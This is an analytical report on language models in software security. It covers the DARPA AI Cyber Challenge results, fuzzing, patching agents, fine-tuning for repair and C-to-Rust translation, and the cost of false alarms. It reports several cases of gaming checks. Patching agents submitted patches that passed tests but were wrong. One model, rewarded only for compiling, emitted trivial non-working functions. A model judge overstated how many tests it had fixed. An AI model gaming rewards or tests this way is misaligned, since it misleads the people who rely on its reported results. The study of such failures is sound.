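The table below lists each team's final score, spending, and number of correct proofs and patches. Some of the proofs may be for real flaws that the organisers had not planted, because those could also earn points.

| Team | Score | Correct proofs | Correct patches | Patch accuracy | Spent on hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 31 | 84% | $29,400 |
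| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 19 | 79% | $21,100 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 20 | 32% | $11,500 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 | 23% | $12,200 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | 100% | $2,900 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 | 75% | $1,100 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 | 33% | $600 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to stability. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on but almost stopped scoring after the third and fourth of the final's seven phases. The likely trigger was a Wireshark task whose compiled files needed about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug proved nearly as many flaws as the winner but lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission code.

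Team Atlanta's system also had failures. It silently did nothing useful on the Java project POI. According to the team's account of the contest, it also skipped patching for any file with "fuzz" in its path, a rule meant to protect the test harnesses. Hours before the deadline, the team noticed that the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the project names, so the rule could have blocked every patch. The projects in the final turned out not to have that prefix. The team credits its win largely to running several independently built systems side by side, so that one could fail without stopping the others.

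Theori lost second place to Trail of Bits because of the accuracy penalty. It had more points before the penalty, but lost 16.3 of them, or 7.2%, and finished 8.7 points behind. Team Atlanta had estimated a loss of nearly 10% by putting Theori's overall accuracy of 44% into the formula. The actual penalty was smaller because the organisers applied the formula to each task separately, and most of Theori's errors were on a few tasks.

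Theori's strategy explains some of those errors. It submitted patches for flaws that it had not triggered, and Trail of Bits understood that Theori allowed up to two of these unproven patches for every patch backed by a proof. Three of the unproven patches were correct. Team Atlanta's system could also write patches without a proof, but the team turned that feature off for the final.

### What fuzzing found and what language models added

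To see how hard the planted flaws were to trigger, Zhang and colleagues ran a standard fuzzer without a language model. They gave it up to six hours and 16 processor cores for each harness that could reach a planted flaw, and repeated the test three times. The fuzzer triggered 34 of the 63 flaws in at least one run, 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The Java programs often expected highly structured input, such as XML, and the fuzzer had poorer starting examples for them. Many of the Java flaws also made a program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly.

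The fuzzer had an advantage over the finalists because the researchers had already picked the right harnesses, while the finalists had to divide their computing power among the contest's 301 harnesses.

Together, the finalists triggered 22 of the 29 flaws that the fuzzer missed, 8 of 10 in C and 14 of 19 in Java. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this success to language models. Trail of Bits, Theori and Fuzzing Brain used little more than basic fuzzing and language models to find flaws, yet each triggered several that fuzzing alone had missed. The attribution is reasonable, but nobody reran the systems without language models.

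Fifteen of the 22 flaws were in tasks that came with a recent code change. A language model could read the change, work out what was wrong and write an input to reach the flaw. Two teams used directed fuzzing, a conventional way to steer a fuzzer towards chosen code, but in these tasks it found nothing that teams without it had missed. Language models also helped when a program accepted only well-formed documents, or when it decoded or decompressed its input first. They did worse when the input had to pass through several cryptographic steps to reach the flaw, because small errors added up.

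None of this required a fine-tuned model. Team Atlanta used its custom model only for patching, so conventional tools and hosted models found the flaws.

### Patches that passed the tests but were wrong

Zhang and colleagues also tested two patching agents outside the contest: MultiRetrieval, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and an August 2025 version of Claude Code. For each flaw, each agent received a triggering input and the resulting crash report, and had three runs with up to three patches per run. Two experts then reviewed every patch that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the project's tests.

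Of MultiRetrieval's 57 passing patches, 26 (46%) were wrong, as were 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38%). Some patches hid the symptom, for example by putting an arbitrary limit on a loop that should have ended by itself. One patch to an image library stopped a crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Another stopped a program that unpacks archives from following a dangerous link, but also rewrote harmless links.

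Between them, the two agents still correctly patched 36 of the 63 flaws. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system reliably combining plain fuzzing with this kind of patching would have finished in the top three.

The more accurate finalists did better. About 16% of Team Atlanta's counted patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' were wrong. Both teams tested their patches against several crashing inputs before submitting them. Shellphish, which also fuzzed each patched program for five minutes, had no wrong patches, though it submitted only 11.

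These error rates are not strictly comparable with those of the two reference agents, because the contest's figures exclude duplicates and patches that failed the project's tests, and each team chose which patches to submit. Kim and colleagues count 42 flaws for which Team Atlanta submitted a patch that passed the tests. Team Atlanta earned points for 31 of them and nothing for the other 11 (26%), though some of those may have been duplicates. By either count, even the winner submitted several patches that passed the tests but that human reviewers rejected. A model trained to pass the same tests would also be rewarded for some wrong patches.

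### Why the published totals differ

The organisers first announced that the systems had found 54 (77%) and patched 43 (61%) of 70 planted flaws. CyberScoop reported those percentages at the time, and Team Atlanta's technical report still uses 70 as the total. An editor's note on DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) corrects the total to 63, which raises the shares to 86% and 68%. Zhang and colleagues also count 63. The corrected announcement describes the 68% as a share of the flaws the systems identified, but the systems patched 68% of all 63 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 they found.

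The number of real, previously unknown flaws also changed. In August 2025, DARPA reported 18, six in C and 12 in Java, with 11 patches, all for Java. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, with patches for 12 of those flaws, but they do not explain the increase. DARPA published its number before disclosure to the maintainers was finished, so later checks probably added some flaws and separated others that had looked like duplicates.

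DARPA's average cost of about $152 per task also needs careful interpretation. Slides from AIxCC define it as the cost of each successful proof, patch, verdict or bundle, and put total spending at $359,000. At $152 each, that would pay for about 2,360 successes, but Zhang and colleagues counted only about 430 correct submissions. DARPA's average may count duplicates, since Lacrosse alone sent more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Dividing total spending by the 99 correct patches gives about $3,600 per patch, though the money also paid for the systems' other work.

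### What the win says about fine-tuning

Team Atlanta's win shows that a system with a fine-tuned component can succeed, but not that the component helped. To measure its effect, someone would have to run the same system with the trained Llama model, the original one, and neither. Team Atlanta's report includes no such comparison, and Zhang and colleagues did not attempt one because of the cost.

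Teams in the contest relied mainly on hosted language models. About 94% of their spending on hosted models went to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the rest went to Google and xAI. These figures exclude models that teams ran themselves, whose cost would appear under cloud computing. Team Atlanta's system included a custom model but still sent almost 700,000 requests to hosted models during the final. The custom model did one narrow job within one of the system's five main parts.

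The contest also gave teams little reason to try open-weight models. Every team had $50,000 of credit for hosted models, and none used all of it. Unspent credit earned no points, so a cheaper model offered no advantage. The code was open source, so nobody had to keep it in-house. A bank that pays for every request and cannot share its code might choose an open-weight model.

A second finalist also fine-tuned an open model but left it out of its final system. Zhang and colleagues say training was uncertain and expensive and good data was hard to get, so prompting the best hosted models was safer. That was sensible for a team with a deadline, but it means the contest barely tested fine-tuned models.

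The results somewhat support the idea that narrow jobs don't need the largest models. Team Atlanta found that GPT-4o-mini, a small hosted model, often did better than larger ones on the team's tasks. Trail of Bits avoided expensive reasoning models and came second. Both teams got these results by dividing the work into small steps, without changing the models' weights.

A fairer test is now easier to set up. All the finalists agreed to release their systems as open source. Team Atlanta's competition version needs a large cloud installation, but the team planned a version that would run on a single workstation. A Georgia Tech laboratory has built OSS-CRS, an open-source platform meant to let parts of different cyber reasoning systems run together. Zhang and colleagues used it to test plain fuzzing and MultiRetrieval, and describe it as a step towards comparing the finalists' techniques under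 equal budgets. They also suggest that future contests add a separate track for systems that use open models.

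## Whether specialisation helps with fuzzing, patching and refactoring

Fuzzing, patching and refactoring look more promising for fine-tuning than vulnerability detection because a computer can test the result. It can measure how much of a program a fuzzer reaches, rerun a crashing input on a patched program, and compare a rewritten function with the original. Detectors often learn from wrong labels, and running the code is not enough to check a label. The published evidence that training helps is strongest for refactoring and weakest for fuzzing.

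### Fuzzing

A model can help a fuzzer by writing the harness, supplying seeds (the starting inputs the fuzzer varies), or writing a generator (a program that produces inputs in the right format). The training signal comes from running the target program. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for programming, recommends rewarding the result of each run first. Trainers can then add a reward for coverage, the amount of the program's code the inputs reach.

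Few published studies seem to have fine-tuned an open model for fuzzing. *LLAMAFUZZ* (2024) added a fine-tuned model to AFL++, a popular conventional fuzzer, to test programs that read structured data. AFL++ mostly changes bytes without knowing the format, so these programs may reject many of its inputs early. The researchers therefore used LoRA to train Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, to vary the inputs. They credit any difference from plain AFL++ to the model, since the rest of the fuzzer was the same. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, and Llama 2 might have helped without it. Each target program also needed its own training run, which took about six hours and used roughly 10,000 examples.

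CovRL-Fuzz, also from 2024, trained its model with a coverage-based reward that favoured inputs reaching rarely visited code and penalised invalid ones. According to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), it found 58 security bugs in JavaScript interpreters, 50 of them previously unknown. This is good evidence that a trained model can find real flaws. To show that the training helped, one would also need to know how many bugs the same model finds without this training in the same computing time.

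General models mostly write programs for the fuzzer to use. *Fuzzing with Agents?* (2026) lists several such systems, including Google's OSS-Fuzz-Gen, whose harnesses real open-source projects have adopted. Another, ELFuzz, has a model repeatedly rewrite an input generator, using coverage to compare the versions. This removes much of the cost advantage of a small specialised model. A model that supplies inputs has to run throughout the fuzzing. Using a large model to write one good harness costs little by comparison, because the fuzzer can then run that harness millions of times without calling the model again.

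Coverage can overstate how well a harness tests its target, whichever kind of model wrote it. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025), which tested harness writing with the untuned hosted model GPT-5 Mini, points out that setup and clean-up code inflates a harness's coverage total. A harness for the contact-card parser might open files and build an empty contact list without passing the parser a name. The researchers therefore counted only the branches that each input reached between the start and end of the target function. High coverage by that measure can still leave a bug untriggered, because a card with a five-letter name can reach every line of the parser without overflowing anything.

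Crashes are closer to what a security team wants, but a large C program may have dozens of reachable ones. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a training reward that compares the type and location of each crash with those of the intended flaw, so the model gets no reward for an unrelated crash. OpenAegis suggests that a model can learn a great deal from examples confirmed by a crash, but it worked from written descriptions of known flaws, which a fuzzer does not have.

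### A 22-billion-parameter model for patches

Researchers grade model-written patches in very different ways. The weakest method compares the patch's text with the developers' own fix. Sultana and colleagues scored their models' fixes this way and concluded that similarity measures are inadequate, because the ones they used disagreed with each other. The two versions of `store_name` shown earlier differ by one character, so a model that returned the flawed version unchanged would score almost perfectly.

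Symbiotic Security's *Reaching Frontier Parity in Security Code Remediation with an On-Premise 22B Model* (2026) uses a static analyser, a program that searches code for dangerous patterns without running it. The company trained Codestral-22B, an open-weight coding model from Mistral, on a single desktop machine with 128 gigabytes of memory and called the result SecFix-V3.

Each training example contained vulnerable code, a correct patch and a plausible but wrong one. The company collected about 20,000 examples and discarded near-duplicates, code that did not parse, and cases where its analyser, opengrep, found nothing wrong with the vulnerable version or still raised the same warning about the correct patch. That left 4,811 examples in 12 languages. Supervised fine-tuning first trained the model to write the correct patches. Direct preference optimisation then trained it to favour the correct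 patch over the wrong one, without a separate model to score the answers. Both stages used LoRA on a compressed copy of the model.

The tests covered writing new Python code from a description and repairing C and C++ code. An answer counted as safe if opengrep reported nothing.

| Model | Safe Python code (121 tasks) | Safe C and C++ repairs (200 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Codestral-22B before training | 81.0% | 79.5% |
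| SecFix-V3 | 85.1% | 98.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.7% | 97.0% |

Symbiotic Security uses "parity" to mean that the 95% confidence intervals for its model and Opus 4.8 overlap. The scores are close for the C and C++ repairs. For Python, Opus 4.8 produced eight more safe answers, and the interval for the difference runs from about 1 percentage point in SecFix's favour to 15 points in Opus's. That range is too wide to show that the models are equal. The company also claims to beat the older Opus 4.7, but it ran that model on only 30 tasks per test, and opengrep flagged only one of Opus 4.7's C and C++ answers. Anthropic has since released stronger models than either version of Opus.

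The improvement over the untrained model is more convincing, with 37 more safe answers out of 200 on C and C++. For one type of buffer overflow, the share of unsafe answers fell from 32% to 3%. But opengrep both filtered the training data and graded the results, so the model may have learned to avoid the patterns that opengrep recognises. Code counts as safe if opengrep has no rule for its flaw, or if the patch deletes the vulnerable feature. The test did not run the patched code, so it could not show whether the rest of the program still worked.

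The company also reports that, on 12 hard cases it picked by hand, Opus 4.8 produced a safe fix every time and SecFix-V3 did so ten times. One of SecFix-V3's failures was a buffer overflow in C. SecFix-V3 also did slightly worse than its base model on insecure deserialisation, where a program rebuilds objects from untrusted data.

Symbiotic credits its gains to a larger and more varied dataset, because an earlier version trained on 836 examples in two languages scored only 76.7% on both tests. But the final version also used a different preference-training setting, and the company tested the earlier one on only 30 tasks per test. More data probably helped, but we can't tell from these runs how much. The age of the base model may also matter. Codestral-22B dates from May 2024, and Qwen3.6-35B, a newer open-weight model without special training, gave safe answers on 26 of 30 C and C++ tasks.

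### Training on patches that run

A stricter grader builds the patched program and tries to crash it. The result is pass or fail, so it can serve as a training reward. Lbath and colleagues use this grader in a method they call Reinforcement Building, which leaves the weights unchanged. A second model reviews each round of repairs and revises the first model's instructions, tools and helper agents. Lbath and colleagues argue that changing the weights requires GPU training for each model and uses only the final score, while their method can use the other feedback from each run.

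A team can use a reliable automatic check to improve a scaffold as well as to fine-tune a model, so having one is not a reason to prefer fine-tuning. Improving the scaffold may be the better choice if the team expects to change models soon.

Running patches during training also takes a lot of preparation, because each example needs an old version of a project that still builds, an input that triggers the flaw, and useful tests. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) avoids this by rewarding patches that match the meaning of a known correct fix, even when the code differs. That makes many more examples usable, but a patch can look equivalent and still fail when it runs. *A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair* (2025) describes another trained repair model, Vul-R2, which starts from a Qwen model, learns from examples to reason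 about flaws in C and C++, and is then trained with reinforcement learning using verifiable rewards.

### A patch that passes every test

Even a patch that runs correctly in every test can be wrong. In this invented version of the contact-card parser, the marked line is the patch:

```c
/* Reads one card. Returns 0 at the end of the file. */
int read_card(FILE *f) {
    char name[64];
    int len = fgetc(f);
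    if (len == EOF) return 0;
    if (len > 63) len = 63;        /* the patch */
    len = fread(name, 1, len, f);
    name[len] = '\0';
    add_contact(name);
    return 1;
}
```

Suppose the proof of vulnerability is a card with a 200-letter name, which overflowed the array in the old code. The patched code reads only the first 63 letters, so it doesn't crash. The project's tests use short names, so they pass too.

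But the other 137 letters remain unread in the file, so the next call takes the 64th letter of the name as the length of a new card. The program turns one long name into four contacts, and the last includes part of the next real card. A correct patch would skip the rest of the name or reject the file, and somebody who knows the program has to choose.

A patch can also make the opposite mistake and leave the flaw in place. A patch that rejected only names longer than 64 letters would have the same flaw as the first version of `store_name`, but the 200-letter proof would fail and the tests would pass. GRPO would reward both bad patches as fully correct. Expert reviews of patches for the AI Cyber Challenge's flaws showed that such patches are not rare.

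More tests would help, but language models do not yet write them reliably. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined this for ordinary programming tasks, where the aim was to add tests that reject known wrong patches. Of the tests that models wrote, 61.9% failed on the correct patch. A model judge reported that new tests had fixed seven weak tasks, but running the tests showed they had fixed only one. Trainers can avoid this mistake by running each new test on a correct patch and a wrong one before using it as a reward. For the card parser, a useful test would read a 200-letter name followed by a normal card and check that the normal card survives.

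### Translating C to Rust

Much of the work on secure refactoring translates C into Rust. Rust's protection against buffer overruns does not extend to code marked `unsafe`, so a translator may preserve a program's behaviour while adding almost no safety. *Translator vs. Challenger* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested the rule-based tool C2Rust on 100 C projects. Its translations passed all the tests for 98 projects, but only 0.13% of the translated functions were free of `unsafe` code.

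DARPA's TRACTOR programme aims to fully automate the translation of C to Rust. DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust* sets the goal of matching the quality and style of a skilled Rust developer. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) describes how MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the participants' tools. The laboratory runs the C and Rust versions on the same inputs and compares the printed output, error messages, return codes and, where relevant, changed files. For a library, it also compares the data returned to the calling program. It publishes some of the test programs in advance and keeps others hidden until the evaluation.

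Okhravi and colleagues describe this as a test-based notion of correctness and do not claim to prove that two programs are equivalent. When behaviour is undefined, the C standard allows a program to do anything. The old parser's response to a 200-letter name is undefined, so the Rust version has no correct result to match. The laboratory currently excludes inputs with known undefined behaviour from its automatic scores and assesses them separately, so the automatic score for behaviour provides little information about the inputs that made the C program dangerous.

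The laboratory measures safety by counting the operations that need `unsafe`. A low count isn't always possible, because a Rust library that C programs call needs some `unsafe` code at the boundary. The count can also mislead. One team produced a safe version of a function along with an `unsafe` wrapper, but the wrapper reimplemented the function instead of calling the safe version.

Okhravi and colleagues mention less drastic ways to protect a program, such as hardened memory allocators and stack canaries, which are values that a compiler places in memory to detect an overrun. These need no language model and leave the source code unchanged, but they don't remove the flaw. A team can also stay in C and send all copying through one checked routine, but published comparisons of trained and general models focus on Rust.

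### How far general models get

Intel takes part in TRACTOR with a tool called IDEAS, which uses unmodified hosted models. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) reports results on 80 C projects of 150 to 3,000 lines. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced Rust that passed every test for 75 projects with test results as feedback during translation, and for 73 without it. GPT-5.4 did so for 70 projects with feedback and 63 without. IDEAS selects the code given to the model, and the compiler rejects any `unsafe` code in the main translation.

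A larger program was harder to translate. IDEAS used Claude Opus 4.6 to translate about 112,000 lines of C from a version of Git into Rust, in 4,600 pieces at roughly 55 cents each, or about $2,500 in total. The team left the project's tests out of the process to see how much repair the result would need. The Rust compiled with no `unsafe` code, but several commands crashed immediately. One cause was a line that compared the memory addresses of two objects instead of their contents. A developer working with a coding assistant got the program through its official benchmark script after eight hours and about $6.50 in model fees.

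Scaffolding also helped on the 100 projects in *Translator vs. Challenger*, without any change to the models' weights. GPT-5.4-mini passed all the tests for 24 projects when simply asked to translate, and for 69 with a scaffold that repaired errors and reused lessons from earlier translations. The open-weight Kimi K2.5 rose from 25 to 67.

### Trained translators against general models

Three studies trained open-weight models to translate C into Rust and scored them by the share of translations that passed all their tests. *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested translation on 515 short programs of the kind used in programming contests. *Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 145 functions from two real projects.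 *Fine-Tuning Qwen3-27B for C-to-Rust Code Translation* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 200 small programs.

| Study | Base model | Before training | After training | General models on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 38.8% | 71.1% | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B 59.0%, GPT-5.4-mini 96.3% |
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 28.3% | 43.5% | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B 41.4% |
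| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B | 72.3% | 87.3% | GLM-5.2 89.9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 90.0% |

Training helped all three models. It let a 7-billion-parameter model match or beat a related model without the training that was more than four times its size. But the strongest general models still did better in every comparison that included them. The result from Zhao and colleagues is the most useful for an organisation that wants to keep its code in-house, because their model came within about five programs of GLM-5.2, which is more than 25 times larger and much harder to host.

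Feng and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of training from that of tooling. With a plain prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model got 4.8% of the functions right before fine-tuning. A scaffold that supplied related code and repaired errors raised this to 28.3%, and adding fine-tuning raised it to 43.5%. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 41.4% in the same scaffold without fine-tuning, three functions fewer than the fine-tuned smaller model, so a team with a larger GPU could have got nearly the same result without training.

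Rewarding the model for code that runs correctly added little in the study by Luo and colleagues. Supervised fine-tuning alone raised the score from 38.8% to 68.4%, and reinforcement learning added less than three points. When they removed the reward for passing tests and kept only a reward for good reasoning, the score fell by about one point, or five programs out of 515. Most of the benefit of running the code probably came earlier, because the supervised examples were translations that had already passed tests.

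A poorly chosen reward can also ruin a model. When Feng and colleagues rewarded a model only for producing code that compiled, it learned to produce trivial functions, such as ones that just stop the program with an error. Almost 98% of its translations compiled, but none of them worked.

Real code often comes with no tests to train on or to show whether a translation that compiles also behaves like the original. Luo and colleagues also translated 107 functions from the Linux kernel and 100 from Huawei, but could check only whether the translations compiled and how much `unsafe` code they used. Their 7-billion-parameter model produced translations that compiled for 38% of the kernel functions and 54% of Huawei's, up from 10% and 20% before training. Feng and colleagues got 7 of 15 Huawei projects to build, the same number as with the untrained 32-billion-parameter model.

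The figures from Zhao and colleagues also call for some caution. Their training pairs came partly from the project behind SACTOR, the translation framework they also used for testing, so the training and test programs could overlap. Claude ran in its own coding scaffold instead of SACTOR. The fine-tuned model scored 70.6% on a general programming benchmark, down from 72.4% before training. The researchers suspect mild forgetting, though a difference of nine tasks out of 500 could be chance.

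### What the equivalence tests missed

All these scores depend on the tests. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) ran the published translations of eleven systems and the original C programs on newly generated inputs, and counted a difference as a defect only where the C program's behaviour was well defined. It found faulty translations from all eleven systems, with 160 defects in total, 93 of which were plain errors on ordinary inputs.

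The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations. In 81 cases, the check had never compared the two programs on an input that would reveal the fault. For example, the command `tail -c 3` should print the last three bytes of a file, but the Rust version printed the last three lines. Another translation ignored a length limit, so it added all of "hello" when asked to add one letter. Even a formal verification tool accepted a function that returned 9 instead of 15, because the test never reached the line that compared the answers.

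Hassnain also tested 34 translations from SACTOR and found defects in five, all of which had passed SACTOR's check. In one case, the test program printed a failure but exited with the success code, and the check looked only at the exit code. Some of the programs counted in the 87.3% that Zhao and colleagues report may therefore be wrong on other inputs. The general models' scores on that test may also include faulty programs, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages.

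Hassnain's own tests also missed bugs. They caught between 20% and 91% of the bugs that Hassnain planted in working translations, depending on the system, so the released translations probably contain more than 160 defects. But checks that compared all of the output on suitable inputs worked well. One system's fuzzer had rejected every faulty file that Hassnain found in its release, and the developers had published those files by mistake.

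Running the code is a good training signal if the inputs are varied enough and the check compares everything that matters. Hassnain surveyed 34 translation systems and found only one whose developers had tested their check on translations they knew to be wrong. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes another TRACTOR team's approach, which uses symbolic analysis (reasoning about a program's possible behaviour without running it on particular inputs) to guide and check the model's translations.

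Better tests are also getting cheaper. Arvinte and Cornelius had Claude Mythos Preview write equivalence tests for 68 C libraries. The tests covered a median of 91% of each library's branches and had a median cost of $4.20. They worked as well as expert-written tests when the team used them as feedback during translation. As in fuzzing, high coverage doesn't guarantee that the tests include the inputs that matter, such as a 64-letter name.

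## How many false alarms defenders can afford

A detector can judge 95% of functions correctly and still swamp a team, because vulnerable functions are rare. Take a program with 10,000 functions, 50 of them vulnerable, and a detector that flags 80% of the vulnerable functions and 5% of the safe ones:

Real reports = 50 × 0.80 = 40

False reports = 9,950 × 0.05 ≈ 498

Precision = 40 / (40 + 498) ≈ 7%

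A reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each report needs about 134 hours, more than three working weeks, to find 40 flaws. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a program that flagged nothing would classify 99.5% of the functions correctly.

The same detector would have a precision of 94% on a benchmark where half the functions are vulnerable. Sultana and colleagues balanced their data this way, and a buyer can't expect the precision from such a test to hold in practice. Recall and the false-positive rate (the share of safe code that a detector flags) hold up better, and a buyer can combine them with an estimate of how rare flaws are to estimate precision.

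Precision also falls as the team fixes flaws. Once the team has fixed 45 of the 50 flaws, another scan finds four of the remaining five and still raises about 500 false alarms, so its precision is below 1%. A detector that can't distinguish vulnerable code from its repaired version will also flag many of the functions the team has just fixed.

If a second check keeps 90% of the real reports and removes 90% of the false ones, 36 real reports and about 50 false ones remain. Precision rises to about 42%, and the reading time falls to about 21 hours. However, four more flaws are missed, which brings the total to 14 out of 50. The calculation assumes that the false alarms from the first check are no harder to rule out than other safe functions, but they may be the ones that look most like vulnerable functions.

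The number of false alarms a team can handle depends on how much time it has to review reports. A team with 20 hours to spare can read 80 reports. If 40 of those are real, the other 40 can be false alarms, so a detector can flag at most 0.4% of the safe functions. The detector in the example flags more than 12 times as many.

### Sorting a scanner's alerts

Security teams already deal with false alarms from conventional scanners. They triage the alerts, separating the real ones from the false ones. *SastBench* (Feiglin and Dar, 2026) tests whether language models can do this.

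The benchmark has 2,737 items, each covering one type of weakness in one version of a project. The 299 real items are CVEs reported after February 2025, too late for the tested models to have seen in training. The other 2,438, or 89%, are alerts from Semgrep's free scanner that match no known CVE in the project, which Feiglin and Dar treat as false. The 89% results from how they assembled the benchmark, but it is realistic, since an industry report they cite found that 91% of 2,166 scanner alerts were noise.

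Their main score is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which also counts true negatives (TN), the safe items that a model correctly dismisses:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores about 0. The models below could read files and search the code, and each had one run.

| Model | Weights | Precision | Recall | MCC |
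|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, detailed security prompt | Hosted | 16.9% | 58.2% | 0.148 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, detailed security prompt | Hosted | 14.0% | 72.2% | 0.110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Hosted | 14.2% | 59.1% | 0.096 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hosted | 14.0% | 56.5% | 0.084 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Open | 14.2% | 46.1% | 0.083 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 12.3% | 54.4% | 0.042 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | Open | 10.5% | 42.3% | −0.011 |
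| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 10.0% | 23.5% | −0.020 |

Passing every alert to a human would give a precision of 10.9%, so Qwen3 Coder and Llama 4 were slightly worse than no triage. The best model kept only 58% of the real alerts and removed about 65% of the false ones. Used as the second check in the example above, it would raise precision from 7% to about 12% but discard 17 of the 40 real reports.

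GPT-OSS-120B did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro when both had the same simple prompt. Its score may be slightly too high, because many of its runs failed on formatting errors and Feiglin and Dar repeated them until they had a complete set. The detailed prompt helped Gemini more than the tools did, since Gemini scored 0.072 when it saw only the flagged lines and had no tools.

All of these models date from 2025, and newer open ones seem to be much better. In *Two Open Models vs the Security Benchmark That Humbles the Frontier*, shmulc tested GLM-5.2 and Tencent's open-weight Hy3 on 165 alerts with about the same share of false alarms. Hy3 had an MCC of 0.70 and GLM-5.2 had 0.62. shmulc works for a security vendor and calls the test a scrappy weekend adaptation. The newer models may have seen some of these CVEs in training. shmulc also rechecked labels only where a model disagreed with them,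 which tends to raise scores because wrong labels stay uncorrected when the models agree with them.

Still, some labels needed correcting. SASTBench labeled a database flaw in the web application WeGIA as a false alarm, although the flaw has its own CVE. Every model that shmulc tested classified the flaw as real.

In a smaller trial with 15 alerts, GLM-5.2 and Hy3 did worse when they could read the whole file or search the project. In one case, Hy3 identified that a program would unpack an archive of any size, then changed its verdict after finding a helper function with a reassuring name. Fifteen alerts are too few to establish a pattern, but the result suggests that more context does not always reduce errors.

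### From 759 crashes to nine flaws

A crash is stronger evidence of a flaw than a written warning, but somebody still has to work out what it means. In *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked models to reproduce known flaws, and many of the inputs also crashed the repaired program, with 759 such crashes across 60 projects. When they ran those inputs on the latest versions, 35 still caused a crash. Manual analysis reduced the 35 to nine separate flaws that nobody had reported.

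noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a post on a company blog, divides these figures to get 84 crashes for every confirmed flaw and treats that as the cost of triage. This overstates the human work, because a machine eliminated 724 of the 759 by running them again. The eliminated crashes weren't all false alarms either. Some inputs exposed incomplete repairs, of which the researchers confirmed 18, and others may have hit flaws that developers had since fixed.

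The same researchers also searched 431 projects for new flaws. GPT-5 produced 56 crashes, from which they confirmed 22 separate flaws, and GPT-4.1 produced 16 crashes that led to seven. About four in ten crashes led to a new flaw, a much higher rate than the 7% in the example. Both models are hosted, and newer ones now outperform them.

### What reading the reports costs

*High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides from October 2026, quotes an estimate from the vendor Contrast Security. An AI scan of 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000 in engineers' time, about 400 times as much as the scan. If those figures are typical, the low running cost of a small specialised model hardly matters, because a free model would save only $315, while one that produced half as many findings would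 save $64,000.

Keshkamat's *Apex Field Report* covers 4,032 findings that Cantina's autonomous testing system, Apex, made during commercial use on 612 live web applications and interfaces between April and July 2026. Apex rated 702 of them high or critical. Cantina's summary doesn't give the overall share of findings that proved valid, and it reports the affected companies' verdicts only for selected cases, so these counts don't show how often Apex is right.

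Each application's owners had a modest number of findings to review. The median application had four and the worst had 55, so at 15 minutes per finding, review would take one hour for the median application and about 14 hours for the worst. A company can probably tolerate fairly low precision at that volume, but the same rate of false alarms is often too much for the maintainer of a widely used open-source program, who gets reports from many people running scanners.

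### What happened to curl

The curl project has the best-documented experience of this. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how seven maintainers assessed the three or four security reports that arrived each week in 2025. On his blog, daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg estimated that each report took three or four people between 30 minutes and three hours each. That is at least an hour and a half of work per report, six times the 15 minutes assumed above.

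Many of the AI-written reports were made up. Stenberg's slides describe one in which the function, the crash and the debugging session were all invented. In earlier years, more than 15% of submissions reported real vulnerabilities, but the share fell below 5% starting in 2025, according to daniel.haxx.se. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that the invented reports had practically disappeared by the spring, even though every recent report had involved AI. By April the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities was back to about 15–16%, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of one of Stenberg's posts. But the volume of reports had doubled, and better reports take longer to assess. A maintainer can dismiss a report about a nonexistent function in minutes but can need days to assess a plausible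 one.

The project stopped accepting reports for all of July 2026. Stenberg called this "possibly our best project decision in a long while" in *What the bliss taught us* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026). The high volume of reports resumed afterwards, with about ten arriving each day during one week in October, according to *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

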